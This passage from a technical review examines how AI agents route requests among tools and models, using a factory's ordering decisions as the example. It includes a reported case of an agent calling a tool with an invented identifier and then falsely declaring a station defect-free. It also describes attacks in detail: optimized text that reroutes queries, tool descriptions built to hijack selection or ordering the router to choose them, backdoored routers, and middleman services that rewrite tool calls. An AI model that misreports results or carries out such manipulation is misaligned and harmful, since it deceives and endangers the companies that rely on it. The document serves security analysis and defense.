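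| Method | All cases | Steady demand | Rising trend | Seasonal demand | H&M products | Random delays and lost orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.802 | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.585 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Formula advises, language model decides | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.644 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Language model forecasts, formula decides | 0.501 | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.661 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

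*Results for Gemini 3 Flash. The four columns from steady demand to H&M products exclude random delays and lost orders. The 0.218 does not quite fit that method's overall average, which implies about 0.24, but the ranking is the same either way.*

The formula did best with steady demand because it assumes that demand doesn't change, while the language model sometimes treated random variation as a real change. When sales were rising, the formula kept averaging in the lower sales of earlier periods. It also counted lost orders as goods on their way, so it ordered too little.

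Part of the language model's advantage may therefore come from the formula's simple demand estimate. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical method could also detect trends and sudden changes. They chose to test whether a language model could handle many kinds of change without a separate method for each.

The best method depends on the conditions, but the researchers did not test a router that chooses among methods. Their averages allow a rough estimate of how much one would have helped. On artificial demand with predictable deliveries, a router that recognized all ten demand patterns and picked the best method for each would have scored 0.721, compared with 0.709 for the best single method. Over all 1,320 cases, a router that knew only whether deliveries were predictable would have scored about 0.549, compared with 0.538 for the best single method.

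Both gains are small because the best single method was usually close to the winner. A router that chose well case by case might gain more. These are also methods for setting orders, and a factory's demand models could differ more from one another.

The experiment tested for overstocking with the newsvendor rule's critical ratio set to 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95. A higher ratio justifies more stock. As the ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods with stock left over increased from 47% to 60% for the formula, but only from 74% to 76% for the language model alone. The language model therefore hardly adjusted to the costs, although delivery delays prevent these shares from matching the critical ratio exactly.

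The language model's forecasts and decisions may both have contributed. When the language model estimated demand and the formula calculated the order, the share at a ratio of 0.50 was 59%, between the formula's 47% and the language model's 74%. A factory that let such an agent set quantities could end up with too much stock, especially of its low-margin products.

### Adding a person

Baek and colleagues also had 69 people play the ordering game in a classroom. Each was assigned three H&M products, with a different arrangement for each:

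| Who decides | With a person | Same method without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the language model's recommendation and reasons | 0.534 | 0.482 |
| Language model, with optional guidance from the person every four periods | 0.464 | 0.482 |

People improved the results when they made each decision themselves, but not when they only gave occasional guidance. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the language model sometimes kept counting them as incoming stock. Participants often corrected for this by ordering more.

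The researchers estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game, did better with the language model than they or the model would have alone. Nobody played the same game under two arrangements, so this estimate comes from comparing groups of about 20 people. With groups that small, chance alone can produce an estimate of 10% or 20%, which makes the lower end of the range less convincing.

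Participants could see past demand, current stock and the language model's reasons. A planner who sees only a proposed quantity has much less information, so the result doesn't show that a simple approval step would work as well.

### Biases in the order quantity

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, looked for errors that people commonly make when ordering stock. They tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 in five simulated supply problems. One was the newsvendor problem, played over 20 rounds, in which people tend to order too close to average demand. The researchers measured this with an anchoring factor α:

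order = μ + (1 − α) × (best order − μ),

where μ is average demand. A model with α = 0 orders the best quantity, and one with α = 1 orders the average.

GPT-4o had an anchoring factor of 1 or 0.925, depending on whether the prompt emphasized profits or losses. GPT-4.1's was about 0.4, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. DeepSeek-V3's factor reached 1.375, so its orders were on the wrong side of the average. A prompt that encouraged more careful reasoning reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's factor from 0.70 to about 0.26.

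Anchoring made orders too small in this test because the product had a high margin. With a low margin, it would make them too large. If the kettle sold for only $25, the best quantity would be about 914, and an agent that produced the average of 1,000 would make 86 too many.

Zhao and colleagues also tested for demand chasing, the habit of ordering more after a period of high demand even when demand varies at random. They measured it as the correlation between each order and the previous period's demand. The language models chased demand less than people do.

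A task that ran over many periods showed clear overstocking. Qwen-2.5-72B held an average of 6.8 periods' worth of demand in stock and ran out in 26% of periods. GPT-4.1 held 2.4 periods' worth and ran out in 25%. Qwen's extra stock gave it no additional protection against running out, and its costs were about twice GPT-4.1's.

In the beer game, a classic exercise in which four companies pass orders along a supply chain, every language model produced a bullwhip effect. The researchers measured this effect by dividing the variation in demand at one stage by the variation at the stage closer to the customer, so a ratio above 1 means that the swings grew. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the only model without anchoring, had the highest ratios, at 19 and 29. So a language model that orders well for one season may still do badly in a supply chain.

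Sharing information between the companies reduced Qwen's ratios from about 14 to 4 and from about 23 to 11. GPT-4o's ratios fell almost to zero, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model copying its partners' actions, so a low ratio does not always indicate good planning. Newer models may behave differently in all of these tests.

### The right tool with invented parameters

An agent can choose the right tool but give it an identifier that doesn't exist. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case from the development of a system for analyzing factory data. A user asked about defects at the bonding station, and the agent called a suitable tool but entered "BOND-1" as the station's identifier instead of "S4". The database returned no records, and the agent reported that the station had no defects and excellent quality, although it had the highest defect rate on the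 line that week.

Chethan, who works for Siemens, then measured how often a model invented identifiers. The experiment used the language model Qwen3-32B, 12 analysis tools and simulated operations in six industries, from aircraft parts to warehousing. The 72 questions used everyday names such as "the bonding station". When the model could enter any text as a parameter, it invented the identifier in 31 of 72 calls (43%). When it had to choose from a list of valid identifiers, it invented none, and all 72 results were correct.

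These mistakes are easy to miss because a tool call has two parts, the tool m and its parameters x. The result depends on both, but a test of the router usually checks only m. Complete recall, for example, would count the bonding-station call as a success. What the agent sees next depends on the parameter:

- If the tool rejects an invalid identifier, the agent gets an error and can try again.
- If the tool searches for it anyway, the agent gets an empty result, which may look like "no defects" or "no stock".
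- If the identifier is valid but belongs to another product, the agent gets a complete and plausible answer about the wrong product.

An empty result could lead the factory's agent to overlook the 300 kettles in its warehouse. Entering another product's identifier can be even harder to detect. If the agent enters the number of a more popular kettle, the seasonal model may return an accurate forecast for that kettle instead of the one the factory plans to make.

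The 43% figure comes from a single author's small, simulated test of one language model. Most of the simulated operations had only six stations, and choosing the right identifier from hundreds may be harder. If the calls were independent, zero errors in 72 calls would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 4%.

Chethan attributes the improvement to an ontology, a structured description of how stations, defects and regulations are related. The ontology supplied the list of identifiers. But he acknowledges that an ordinary list of permitted values, which the experiment did not test separately, would probably have prevented most of the errors.

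The number of correct answers without the list is also unclear, because one table and the text contradict each other. The table gives 14 correct results and counts 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers, but the text says the 27 empty results came from invented identifiers.

### Choosing among forecasting models

Xu and colleagues surveyed forecasting agents and found mixed evidence on whether language models improve forecasts. One study removed the language model from several forecasting systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. A larger study found that language models did help and attributed the earlier result to its limited scale. The two studies used different methods, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

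A language model has a clearer role when the relevant information is in text. In a system called EventCast, for example, a language model summarizes upcoming events for a separate demand model. In the factory, a language model could similarly extract a discount's start date from the marketing calendar and pass it to the promotions model, which would make the forecast.

The survey also covers systems that come closer to routing. One uses a language model to coordinate three forecasting methods for small electricity grids, with synthetic data. Another, CastFSR, switches between three modes depending on how complex the data is: a fast mode, one that uses more context and one that reviews its own work. According to Xu and colleagues, average benchmark results don't yet show that such routers are reliable in difficult cases.

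The survey recommends comparing such a system with both a random choice and an oracle that always picks the best option. A comparison with one default model is not enough, because the system may do better simply by having better models available. The two benchmarks allow a simple measure:

selection skill = (random error − router error) / (random error − oracle error).

Suppose the average error is 300 units when the factory chooses among its demand models at random, 220 with the router and 180 with the oracle. The router's selection skill is then 80 / 120, or 67%, but the factory would still do better to use the seasonal model every time if that model's average error were 210. The comparison should therefore include the best single model, as with model routers.

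The factory could also average several forecasts instead of choosing one. Xu and colleagues point out that combinations of methods have done well in major forecasting competitions. If two demand models each forecast 1,000 kettles and the promotions model forecasts 1,400, the average is 1,133. Averaging reduces the promotions model's overestimate when there is no discount, but makes the forecast too low when there is one.

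None of the experiments described here measured how well an agent chooses among demand models, so they can't show how often the $2,820 mistake in the kettle example would occur in practice.

### From a wrong route to a real surplus

Developers are already connecting forecasts to orders. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of concept with a large supermarket chain, in which agents handle forecasting, stock monitoring, purchasing and communication with suppliers. A manager must approve important actions, such as confirming a supplier's order. A forecasting error could reach an order in this system, but the paper does not report a case where one did.

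There are no known documented cases of an agent's routing choice causing a company to overproduce. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because companies have little reason to publish their planning mistakes. Such a mistake may also be hard to recognize, because leftover stock is common even after a good forecast. If nobody recorded which demand model the agent used, an investigator may be unable to identify the cause.

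The evidence therefore supports only parts of the link between misrouting and overproduction. Agents choose wrong tools in tests, an unsuitable forecast can raise production, and some language models overstock in simulations, but a study that follows a routing choice through to unsold goods is still missing.

An experiment could measure the cost of a wrong route by giving an agent several demand models and recording which one it picks. The researchers would then simulate the same season with the agent's choice and again with the most suitable model, keeping the inputs and the ordering rule the same. The cost would be the difference in profit between the two simulations.

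## How can an attacker steer the router?

Most of the wrong routes described so far were accidental, but an attacker can also cause them. A router bases its choice on the request q and the catalogue M, so we can write the choice as r(q, M). An attacker can change q by adding text to a request, change M by adding a tool or editing a tool's description, or change r by tampering with the router. In the factory, a supplier can add text to a request by sending an email. The maker of an external tool can edit its description, and a company that runs a routing service can alter everything that passes through it.

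### Text added to a request

The owner of a model router often has a spending policy, such as sending at most half of all queries to the strong model. Shafran and colleagues tested whether a user could break such a policy by adding unrelated text to a query. They note that a saboteur may want to run up a company's bill, while an ordinary user may want better answers than the price covers. If an app charges $0.01 per query and an answer from the strong model costs $0.03, the user gains $0.02 on every query that the added text moves to the strong model.

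The researchers used an automated search to find text that raised a router's score, then added the same text to the start of every query. The text was about ten tokens long and made no sense to a human reader. Even for the slowest router, the search took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

They measured success with an upgrade rate u, the share of queries originally bound for the cheap model that went to the strong model instead. If the strong model received a share s of all queries before the attack, and no query moves the other way, its new share is

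s + (1 − s) × u.

The table gives the upgrade rates for the four RouteLLM routers when the attacker had full knowledge of the router.

| Router | MT Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLM scorer | 73% | 95% | 94% |

*Averages over ten added texts per router, tested on 72 MT Bench questions and 100 questions from each of the other benchmarks.*

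Even the lowest rate, 73%, raised the strong model's share from 57% to 88% (57% + 43% × 0.73).

The attacker didn't need to control the whole prompt. On MMLU and GSM8K, the added text came after fixed instructions about the format of the answer. A supplier's email similarly comes after the agent's own instructions.

The added text did little harm to the answers. With GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62–68%, depending on the router, to 85–90%, because more questions reached GPT-4. In other tests, the language model's output sometimes noted that part of the query looked jumbled, then answered the question anyway. A router can't ignore the jumbled part in this way because it turns the whole text into one score.

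Random tokens, chosen without any search, also changed the route of between 6% and 97% of the queries, depending on the router and the benchmark. This suggests that unusual text can change a route by accident, for example when a supplier's email contains a garbled attachment.

### Routers the attacker cannot inspect

RouteLLM's routers are public, but a company may keep its own router secret. Shafran and colleagues therefore developed text on one of the four routers and used it against the other three. The text rerouted an average of 70.2% of the queries (57% on MMLU and 73% on GSM8K), compared with 93.9% when the attacker knew the router. Longer text raised the 70.2% average to 84.2%.

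These figures may be too high for an attack on an unrelated router, because all four routers came from the same project and were trained on similar data. Tests on commercial services in about November 2024 give a better idea of what an outsider could do. These tests used 40 texts, ten from each RouteLLM router, on the 72 MT Bench questions.

| Service | Strong model's share before | Queries moved to the strong model | Cost |
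|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% | 1.7 times as high |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15–21% | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | All with 9 of the 40 texts, none with the other 31 | Over 8 times as high when it worked |

*GPT-4o was the strong model in all three tests.*

Shafran and colleagues conclude that the attack still works on NotDiamond but that the service is more robust than Unify. The attack raised the strong model's share of queries by at most about 3 percentage points. Without the added text, only 18% of the queries went to the cheap model, so the upgrades added at most 4 points to the strong model's share. The added text also moved 1% to 3% of the other queries to the cheap model, which canceled part of this gain.

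OpenRouter's all-or-nothing result is harder to interpret because the service did not document its method, so the researchers could not explain why some texts worked and others had no effect. Still, an attacker could try several texts and would need only one to work. These figures show that such attacks have worked on commercial routers, but the services have probably changed since 2024, so the success rates may be different now.

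### Pushing requests up or down

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these attacks by aim. In cost escalation, the attacker moves simple queries to an expensive model. In quality hijacking, the attacker moves difficult queries to a weak one. In safety bypass, the attacker gets a harmful request sent to a model with weaker safeguards, and some routers were much more vulnerable to this than others. For the first two aims, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker intercepts someone else's query and adds text to it.

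They tested the four RouteLLM routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the cheap one, and set the thresholds so that each model received half of the queries. The table compares two kinds of added text on GSM8K: unreadable text from a search that uses the router's scores, as in Shafran and colleagues' attack, and readable text written by a language model.

| Router | Moved to the strong model: unreadable text | Moved to the strong model: readable text | Moved to the cheap model: unreadable text | Moved to the cheap model: readable text |
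|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 90% | 79% | 71% | 18% |
| Matrix factorization | 99% | 63% | 95% | 77% |
| BERT classifier | 99% | 90% | 74% | 39% |
| LLM scorer | 86% | 41% | 10% | 30% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the readable text as an attack that requires no knowledge of the router. But the language model wrote it from sample queries that the researchers had selected using scores from the same four routers. An attacker without those scores would have to select the samples another way and might do worse.

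Moving queries to the cheap model was harder, especially with the LLM scorer. On MMLU, text meant to lower this router's score raised it, and the share of queries sent to the cheap model fell from 50% to 32.5%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that adding almost any text makes a query look more complex. Shafran and colleagues saw the same reversal. When they tried to move queries to the cheap model, the LLM scorer redirected at most 5% of the queries it had originally sent to the strong model, but it moved 21% to 55% of those it had originally sent to the cheap model to the strong one.

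Where the downgrade did work, accuracy dropped sharply. With the matrix factorization router, it fell from 38% to 15% on GSM8K, almost as low as Mixtral's 14%.

For the factory, a downgrade would be the more serious attack. At the prices used earlier, moving 1,000 supplier emails from the cheap language model to the strong one costs an extra $30. But a supplier that wants to hide a late delivery could add text to its email that makes the router assign the summary to the cheap model. If the summary omits the delay, the whole production plan may be wrong. Cost escalation matters more to companies that process millions of queries.

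None of these tests involved a router that chooses among demand models. Such a router would probably have the same weakness if it scored the text of a request, but these figures are not enough to estimate how often attacks on it would succeed.

### Detecting added text

A filter can detect the nonsense text in altered queries, but an attacker can choose text that evades it. Shafran and colleagues filtered queries by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. For one router, the filter caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. When the researchers searched for text that also had a normal perplexity, the filter caught none of the altered queries. This restriction made the attack less effective in some cases. The upgrade rate fell from 100% to 66% for the BERT classifier on MMLU, but only from 100% to 98% for matrix factorization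 on GSM8K.

A vote among several routers didn't stop the attack either. When Zhang and colleagues had the four RouteLLM routers decide by majority, the added text still succeeded at least 99% of the time. In one of these routers, the LLM scorer, they found that simple queries with added text had representations close to those of truly complex queries, which may explain the result. If the other routers confuse the two in the same way, the majority will be wrong as well.

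Zhang and colleagues then built a detector, also called RerouteGuard, that checks each query before it reaches the router:

1. It pairs the new query with four ordinary queries from its training data.
2. For each pair, a small language model estimates whether both queries belong to the same category, ordinary or altered.
3. If more than two of the four pairs don't match, the detector blocks the query.

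The researchers trained the model with contrastive learning, which gives similar embeddings to queries of the same category and different embeddings to queries of different categories. A simpler version that judged each query alone, without comparing it with ordinary queries, wrongly flagged more than 85% of the ordinary questions on MMLU and GSM8K. The full detector takes about 9 milliseconds per query, less than any of the four routers.

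Zhang and colleagues report over 99% accuracy and an average false-positive rate below 2.5%, although their conclusion gives a looser false-positive figure of less than 4%. They tested the detector on new attack texts, but these came from the same three attack methods as the training data, so the results don't show how well it would detect a fourth method.

Half of the queries in these tests were attacks, but attacks are probably rare in normal use. If one query in 1,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly blocks 2.5% of the rest, it produces about 25 false alarms for every real attack. In another test, it mistook about 4% of 11,421 complex but ordinary questions for attacks. Such errors could be harmful because they block the requests that most need the strong model.

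The researchers also tested attackers who adapt to the detector. An attacker who could see the scores of both the router and the detector had no success. One with full knowledge of both still moved 26% to 32% of the queries, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. The detector therefore makes attacks harder, but its high accuracy does not show that it can resist attackers who adapt to it. The researchers tried only one way of adapting for each level of access, and a more persistent attacker might find a better one.

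Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody has proved an upper limit on how often detectors of this kind fail, and this applies to RerouteGuard. They also criticize such detectors for not being tested against adaptive attackers, but RerouteGuard has been.

### Tool descriptions written to win

An attacker who can't access the request may still be able to add a tool to the catalogue. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolHijacker, an attack on systems that shortlist tools with an embedding search and then let a language model choose. The malicious tool's description has to get the tool shortlisted and then get the model to choose it.

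In Shi and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew what kind of task to target, such as questions about the weather, but not how users would word their requests. The attacker also didn't know which other tools were in the catalogue, which search method and language model the system used, or how long the shortlist was. The attacker was not allowed to send test queries, so Shi and colleagues refined the description on an imitation of such a system that they had built.

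Researchers tested the attack on eight language models and four search methods. On the MetaTool benchmark, the malicious tool always reached the shortlist. GPT-4o then selected it in 96.43% of cases, although the researchers had refined its description with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B.

This is far above the 21.6% that Anand and Chattaraj found for tools with exaggerated descriptions. The two figures come from different language models and tasks. Shi and colleagues also optimized their descriptions to be chosen, whereas Anand and Chattaraj wrote theirs to diagnose a type of mistake.

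Each description in this attack targets only one kind of task, so a router that picks the attacker's tool for weather questions won't necessarily pick it for forecasting requests. The attacker also has to get the tool into the catalogue, which may be easy if an agent can pick tools from an open marketplace but would be difficult in the factory, where someone selected all eight options.

Shi and colleagues tried five defenses, and none was sufficient. The attack still succeeded 99.71% of the time against StruQ, which trains a language model to ignore instructions in its data. This may be because a router has to use tool descriptions to choose a tool. A description can be persuasive without containing any instructions. A perplexity filter set to flag fewer than 1% of harmless descriptions missed 85.71% of the malicious ones from one version of the attack. That version used a language model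 to write fluent text, which a filter for strange wording is likely to miss.

A router that chooses among agents has a similar problem. Under Agent2Agent, a Google protocol adopted by more than 150 organizations, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its skills. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the protocol doesn't verify these claims, so an agent could claim a skill it lacks, receive sensitive tasks and return invented results.

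### Instructions addressed to the router

A much cruder description can also work. Rai put one malicious tool in a catalogue and checked how often the router passed it on to the agent in 39 tasks. The router was a language model prompted to select suitable tools. When the tool's description stated that the router must choose it for every task, the router passed it on in all 39. The router never passed it on with either of two softer wordings.

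Rai also tested the insistent wording on the trained scoring router from the main test. That router passed the malicious tool along in 62% of the tasks, compared with 69% for the untrained version. The difference is about three tasks, too few to conclude that training helped. Rai reports no results for the softer wordings with the scoring routers.

The test was exploratory and used a single malicious tool. If the tasks were independent, zero successes in 39 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. The figures also count how often the router offered the tool to the agent, not how often the agent called it. Still, they undermine the argument that routers limit what an agent can do by giving it a short list of tools, because an attacker who can get a tool onto that list can bypass the limit.

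Plain instructions were much less reliable in Shafran and colleagues' tests. The researchers tried four instructions that told the router to treat the query as difficult. They wrote two themselves, had Gemini and GPT-4o write one each, and put each one in front of the benchmark questions.

| Router | Cheap-model queries moved to the strong model, as instructed | Strong-model queries moved to the cheap model instead |
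|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 4–100% | 0–77% |
| Matrix factorization | 0% | 31–100% |
| BERT classifier | 0–100% | 0–95% |
| LLM scorer | 0–55% | 0–43% |

*Ranges over four instructions and three benchmarks.*

None of the four instructions worked on the matrix factorization router. On GSM8K, all four moved every strong-model query to the cheap model, the opposite of what an attacker would want. One instruction moved at least 98% of the BERT classifier's cheap-model queries to the strong model on every benchmark, but the other three often failed.

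The contrast with Rai's result probably comes from how the routers process text. A prompted language model is trained to follow instructions, so it may follow one in a tool description. The BERT classifier and the matrix factorization router are trained only to predict which queries tend to need a strong model. For these routers, an instruction just adds words to the query, which can raise or lower the score.

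Rai's scoring router falls in between. It is also a language model, but it scores each tool on a fixed question, whether the task needs it. A description that says every task needs the tool seems to supply the answer directly, which may explain why such descriptions often fooled the router. However, RouteLLM's LLM scorer is also based on a language model, and the instructions moved at most 55% of its cheap-model queries. The comparison is not exact, because Rai put the instruction in a tool description, while Shafran and colleagues put it in the request.

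Replacing a prompted router with a trained classifier may protect the system against an attacker's simple instructions, but not against text the attacker has optimized for that classifier.

### Tools that change after approval

Shi and colleagues note that an MCP server can change a tool's description after the tool has been approved, which security researchers call a rug pull. According to Lotfi and colleagues, many clients never check the definition again. The router then reads a description that the person who approved the tool did not review.

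The new description can steer the router without containing an instruction. Suppose the factory buys a promotions model from a supplier and approves it in March, with a description that correctly limits it to discount periods. The supplier charges for each call, so in August it changes the description to "accurate forecasts for all consumer products". If the router then picks this model for September's fans, the forecast may be too high and the factory may make too many, although nobody attacked the factory's own software.

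A tool can also change its behavior while its description stays the same. Lotfi and colleagues cite the email tool postmark-mcp, which worked correctly for fifteen releases before someone added one line that secretly sent a copy of every outgoing email to an attacker. The tool had reached hundreds of organizations before it was removed. A router that read only the description would have had no reason to stop choosing it.

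The simplest way to verify descriptions is to store a copy of each approved entry and compare it with the current one before the router reads it. If the entry has changed, the system can withhold the tool until someone reviews it. This check would stop the altered promotions model, but not postmark-mcp, where the change was in the tool's behavior. It also can't help if the description was already misleading when someone approved it.

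Another defense is to replace the supplier's wording. Rai mentions TRUSTDESC, a system that generates trusted tool descriptions. A company with a short catalogue could also write the descriptions itself. For the promotions model, the factory might write, "Forecasts sales during a planned discount. Do not use without one." This would remove the supplier's exaggerations and any hidden instructions, and add a warning about when not to use the tool, which many descriptions omit.

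Rewriting only helps if the new text is based on what the tool does. A language model that paraphrases the supplier's description may remove an instruction but keep a false claim. Someone could test the tool on past sales and describe the results, but this takes more work and has to be repeated when the tool changes. Shi and colleagues' five defenses did not include rewriting or verification, so their results don't show how well either would work against ToolHijacker.

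### Routers with a hidden trigger

An attacker with access to a router's training could give it a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it pick the route the attacker wants when a request contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The router works normally on other requests, so a test on ordinary requests won't reveal the backdoor unless one of them happens to contain the trigger.

Lotfi and colleagues warn that an attacker could tamper with a router's training data, learned parameters or thresholds before deployment. Methods for tracing the origin of AI components don't yet cover routers. Changing a threshold is the simplest of these attacks, since the attacker needs only permission to edit a setting.

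The effect of the extra MMLU questions on RouteLLM's routers suggests that a small amount of data may be enough to influence a router. Those examples were legitimate and improved the routers, so they don't prove that an attacker could plant a backdoor with as few. But much of RouteLLM's original data came from public votes, and a company that trains on such votes can't easily check who cast them. In principle, the same concern applies to any router that keeps learning from its users' behavior, as the one in ChatGPT did.

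Citing earlier research, Lotfi and colleagues report that trained neural routers are more vulnerable than similarity routers to both backdoors and added text. This is plausible for backdoors because similarity routers have no training process to manipulate, although an attacker could still tamper with their stored examples. The evidence for added text is less clear. Shafran and colleagues' attack moved at least 90% of the queries on the router that used similarity-weighted ranking, but as few as 78% on one benchmark for the trained matrix factorization router.

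### Services between the agent and the model

Many companies connect their agents to language models through an outside service, often called an API router. Some of these services choose the model, while others only forward requests to the one the customer has named. Either way, the service receives each request in readable form, sends it to the model's provider and passes the answer back, so it could read or change the request and the answer.

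Unlike in the earlier attacks, the language model may work correctly in this one. The provider sends the model's explanation and the tool call that goes with it, but a dishonest service can alter them before delivery. The agent cannot detect the change, so it carries out the altered tool call as if it came from the model.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested what happens next with four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They set up their own router and wrote 400 malicious changes for it to make. These changes had four levels of subtlety:

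- The router replaced the whole answer with a malicious tool call.
- It kept the answer and added a malicious call at the end.
- It inserted a malicious call and rewrote the explanation to match.
- It generated a new answer that blended the malicious call into the model's normal style.

Without added safeguards, the agents' defense success rate was 0% at every level. Fu and colleagues then tried two safeguards, a list of permitted actions and a review by another language model. Both reduced the risk in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attack.

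An agent normally carries out the tool calls it receives, and it had no way to check where these came from, which makes the result less surprising. Fu and colleagues also say that most developers let coding agents act without confirming each step, so a person has few chances to notice. The 0% shows what a dishonest service could do but doesn't measure how likely a company is to encounter one.

Fu and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' survey of 428 commodity routers. Nine of them (2.1%) inserted malicious tool calls, and 18 (4.2%) misused login credentials that passed through them. The counts don't show how much traffic these routers handled, so the share of affected requests could be much higher or lower than these percentages.

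A company that runs its own router avoids relying on an outside routing service, but attackers can still compromise the router's software. LiteLLM, an open-source router, has been downloaded more than 240 million times from one software registry. In March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions that stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Installing either version would have compromised a company's own router.

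In the factory, such a change could cause overproduction. If the strong language model correctly proposes 1,135 kettles and a dishonest service changes the order to 1,535, the factory can expect the same surplus as with the wrong promotions forecast in the earlier example. If the service also rewrites the explanation to mention a planned discount, the planner who confirms the order will see a reason that fits the quantity. Checking the router's choice of demand model wouldn't reveal the change, because that choice was correct.

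A service could also cheat by charging for the strong model and sending the request to a cheaper one, without changing any answer. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that records of routing decisions could help expose this, but note that current monitoring frameworks don't collect these records.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the model's provider has to help guarantee that the model's answers arrive unchanged. For example, the provider could digitally sign each answer, and the agent's software could refuse any tool call whose signature doesn't match. If the signature also covered the request and the model's name, the customer could detect a changed request or a cheaper model. But the service could still read everything the factory sends, including its suppliers' prices.

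## How does a wrong route expose the system to prompt injection?

A prompt injection begins when an attacker puts hostile text where the agent may find it, such as in an email or on a web page. The route then affects whether a language model reads the text, how likely that model is to follow it, and what the agent can do if the model follows it. A wrong route can therefore increase the risk, although an injection can also work without one, as the rhyming email did.

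In the factory, a wrong route can add to the risk of prompt injection in four ways. The last two rows of the table are based on a catalogue that also contains a read-only stock query and two sub-agents. The purchasing agent shows the planner every purchase before making it, while the reporting agent can run scripts without asking anyone.

| Step | Suitable route | Wrong route | What the wrong route adds |
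|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast September's fans | Seasonal model, which reads only sales data | Web search | Text that anyone may have written |
| Weigh a supplier's proposed contract change | Strong language model | Cheap language model | Possibly a greater chance of obeying hostile text |
| Check how many fans are in the warehouse | Stock query | Order tool, which also shows stock levels | The power to place orders |
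| Buy more motors | Purchasing agent | Reporting agent | Purchases that the planner never sees |

### Four chances multiplied

For a wrong route to cause harm through an injection, four things have to happen in the same request:

P(harm) = P(wrong route) × P(hostile text) × P(model obeys) × P(harmful action available)

Each chance assumes that the earlier events have happened. For example, P(hostile text) is the chance that the wrong route leads the system to hostile text, which may be much higher for a web search than for the company's own files.

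Suppose the router sends 2% of requests down a wrong route, 0.1% of those meet hostile text, the model obeys it 15% of the time, and a harmful action is always available. These numbers are invented. The product is

0.02 × 0.001 × 0.15 × 1 = 0.000003,

or 3 harmful actions per million requests. An agent that handled 1,000 requests a day would cause roughly one a year.

This average is misleading because it describes chance encounters. An attacker may be able to force the route, plant the text, or do both.

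| What the attacker controls | Wrong route | Hostile text | Model obeys | Harmful actions per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 0.1% | 15% | 3 |
| The route | 100% | 0.1% | 15% | 150 |
| The text | 2% | 100% | 15% | 3,000 |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 15% | 150,000 |

*The last three rows count only requests that the attacker targets.*

An attacker who controls both the route and the instruction is limited only by the injection's 15% success rate. A single email may provide this control if it contains the instruction and is worded to attract the route. The attacker can also send several emails. If each has an independent 15% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56% with five emails and 96% with twenty. Repeating the same text may add little, because the model may react the same way each time, but the attacker can vary the wording.

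Halving the router's ordinary error rate would halve the 3 per million but leave the 15% unchanged. To defend against an attacker who controls both the route and the text, the factory has to use a model that obeys injected instructions less often or make the harmful action unavailable.

Researchers have measured some of these chances, but not all four in one system, so any figure for the four multiplied together combines results from different systems. Tests on ordinary requests measure how often routers choose wrongly. Injection tests usually measure the last two chances together, because researchers plant the text and ensure the agent has the means to do harm. None of the tests described here measured how often a company's agents encounter hostile text in normal use. Lotfi and colleagues note that the effect of routing decisions on later tool calls and delegation "remains largely unexplored".

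### A tool that brings in untrusted content

The seasonal model receives only numbers from the company's records, so an outsider's web page can't reach it. If the router picks the web search instead, a language model reads pages that the company doesn't control, which increases the system's exposure to prompt injection. The size of the increase depends on how often routers pick such tools unnecessarily. In Zeng and colleagues' test, leading models called an irrelevant tool about 20% of the time, which suggests that this may not be rare.

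The risk of prompt injection also depends on the channel through which hostile text reaches the agent. In *LivePI* (2026), injections in group chats succeeded against every model tested, while those in emails succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. On Gist, a GitHub service for sharing short files, none succeeded against four of the models, but 20% did against Gemini 3.1 Pro. *LivePI* attributes the group-chat result at least partly to the way the agent handled chat content. A router may therefore increase the risk by taking a supplier's message from a group chat instead of an email, even though the same supplier wrote both.

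*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a system of six agents that analyzed companies' financial filings. Hostile text worked in 48% of attempts when it was in retrieved documents and in 44% when it was in results from outside tools, but in only 16% to 22% when the user typed it. The researchers tried 50 texts for each type of attack and rewrote those that failed. They ran every attack on three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate, so the percentages are probably too high for a typical current system. The difference between tool results and user messages is more informative because they measured both in the same way.

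A more recent benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), found an average attack success rate of 15.4% when a program checked the outcome and 19.6% when a language model judged it. The invented 15% is therefore a realistic average for text planted by an attacker, although the rate varied widely between tasks. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so a company can't rely on refusals to alert it to an attack.

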